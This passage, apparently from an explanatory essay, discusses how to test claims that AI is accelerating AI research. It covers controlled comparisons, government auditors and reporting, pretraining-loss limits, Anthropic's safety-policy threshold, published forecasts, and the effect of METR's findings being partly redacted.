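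A company could test the disagreement directly by giving two research groups equivalent staff, AI tools and compute for six months, with an AI choosing one group's projects and experienced researchers choosing the other's. Outsiders would compare the results on tests that neither group had seen. In mathematics, researchers could rate questions without knowing whether a person or an AI had posed them. The existing evidence slightly favours Ord's caution, since Mythos Preview seldom improved on the good decisions of Anthropic's researchers. But that model dates from the spring, and the test covered single decisions rather than months of research.

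### Regular reports and outside checks

GovAI's paper recommends that governments place auditors inside the leading companies and require regular reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, how companies divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. The breakdown of spending would be especially useful, because models of the feedback loop need to separate labour from compute. Records of how staff spend their time would also show which tasks still depend on people.

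OpenAI and Anthropic have published their pretraining losses, a kind of data that Kaplan says companies rarely share. Pachocki proposed that companies go further and agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their AI. They would then have to keep measuring their progress consistently. But a limit on pretraining might push companies towards reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture, so they would need to report on that as well.

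Another possible test comes from Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Crossing it once would not show whether progress will keep accelerating. If METR repeated its assessment in late 2027, a second year at about the same pace would suggest that the pace had doubled and stayed there, while a much faster year would suggest that faster progress was causing further acceleration.

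Forecasts made beforehand would make a second assessment more informative. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's central finding surprised him. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. If Anthropic published them after releasing the model, other researchers could check how well the company understood its own progress.

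Secrecy makes these claims harder to test. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts METR's view that Anthropic's public report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as roughly twofold instead of less than twofold.

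Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted would not settle the debate. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also unsure how to put it together. But publication would let more people look for explanations that METR and Anthropic missed. After OpenAI published its loss curve, for instance, gw used public information to propose an explanation that did not depend on AI doing the research.

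Anthropic's concern about helping other developers is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the results of Davidson's comparison. Outsiders would need only a few efficiency ratios, from which competitors could learn something about how far ahead Anthropic was but not how to catch up. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, and a subpoena could give legislators the full report without making it public.
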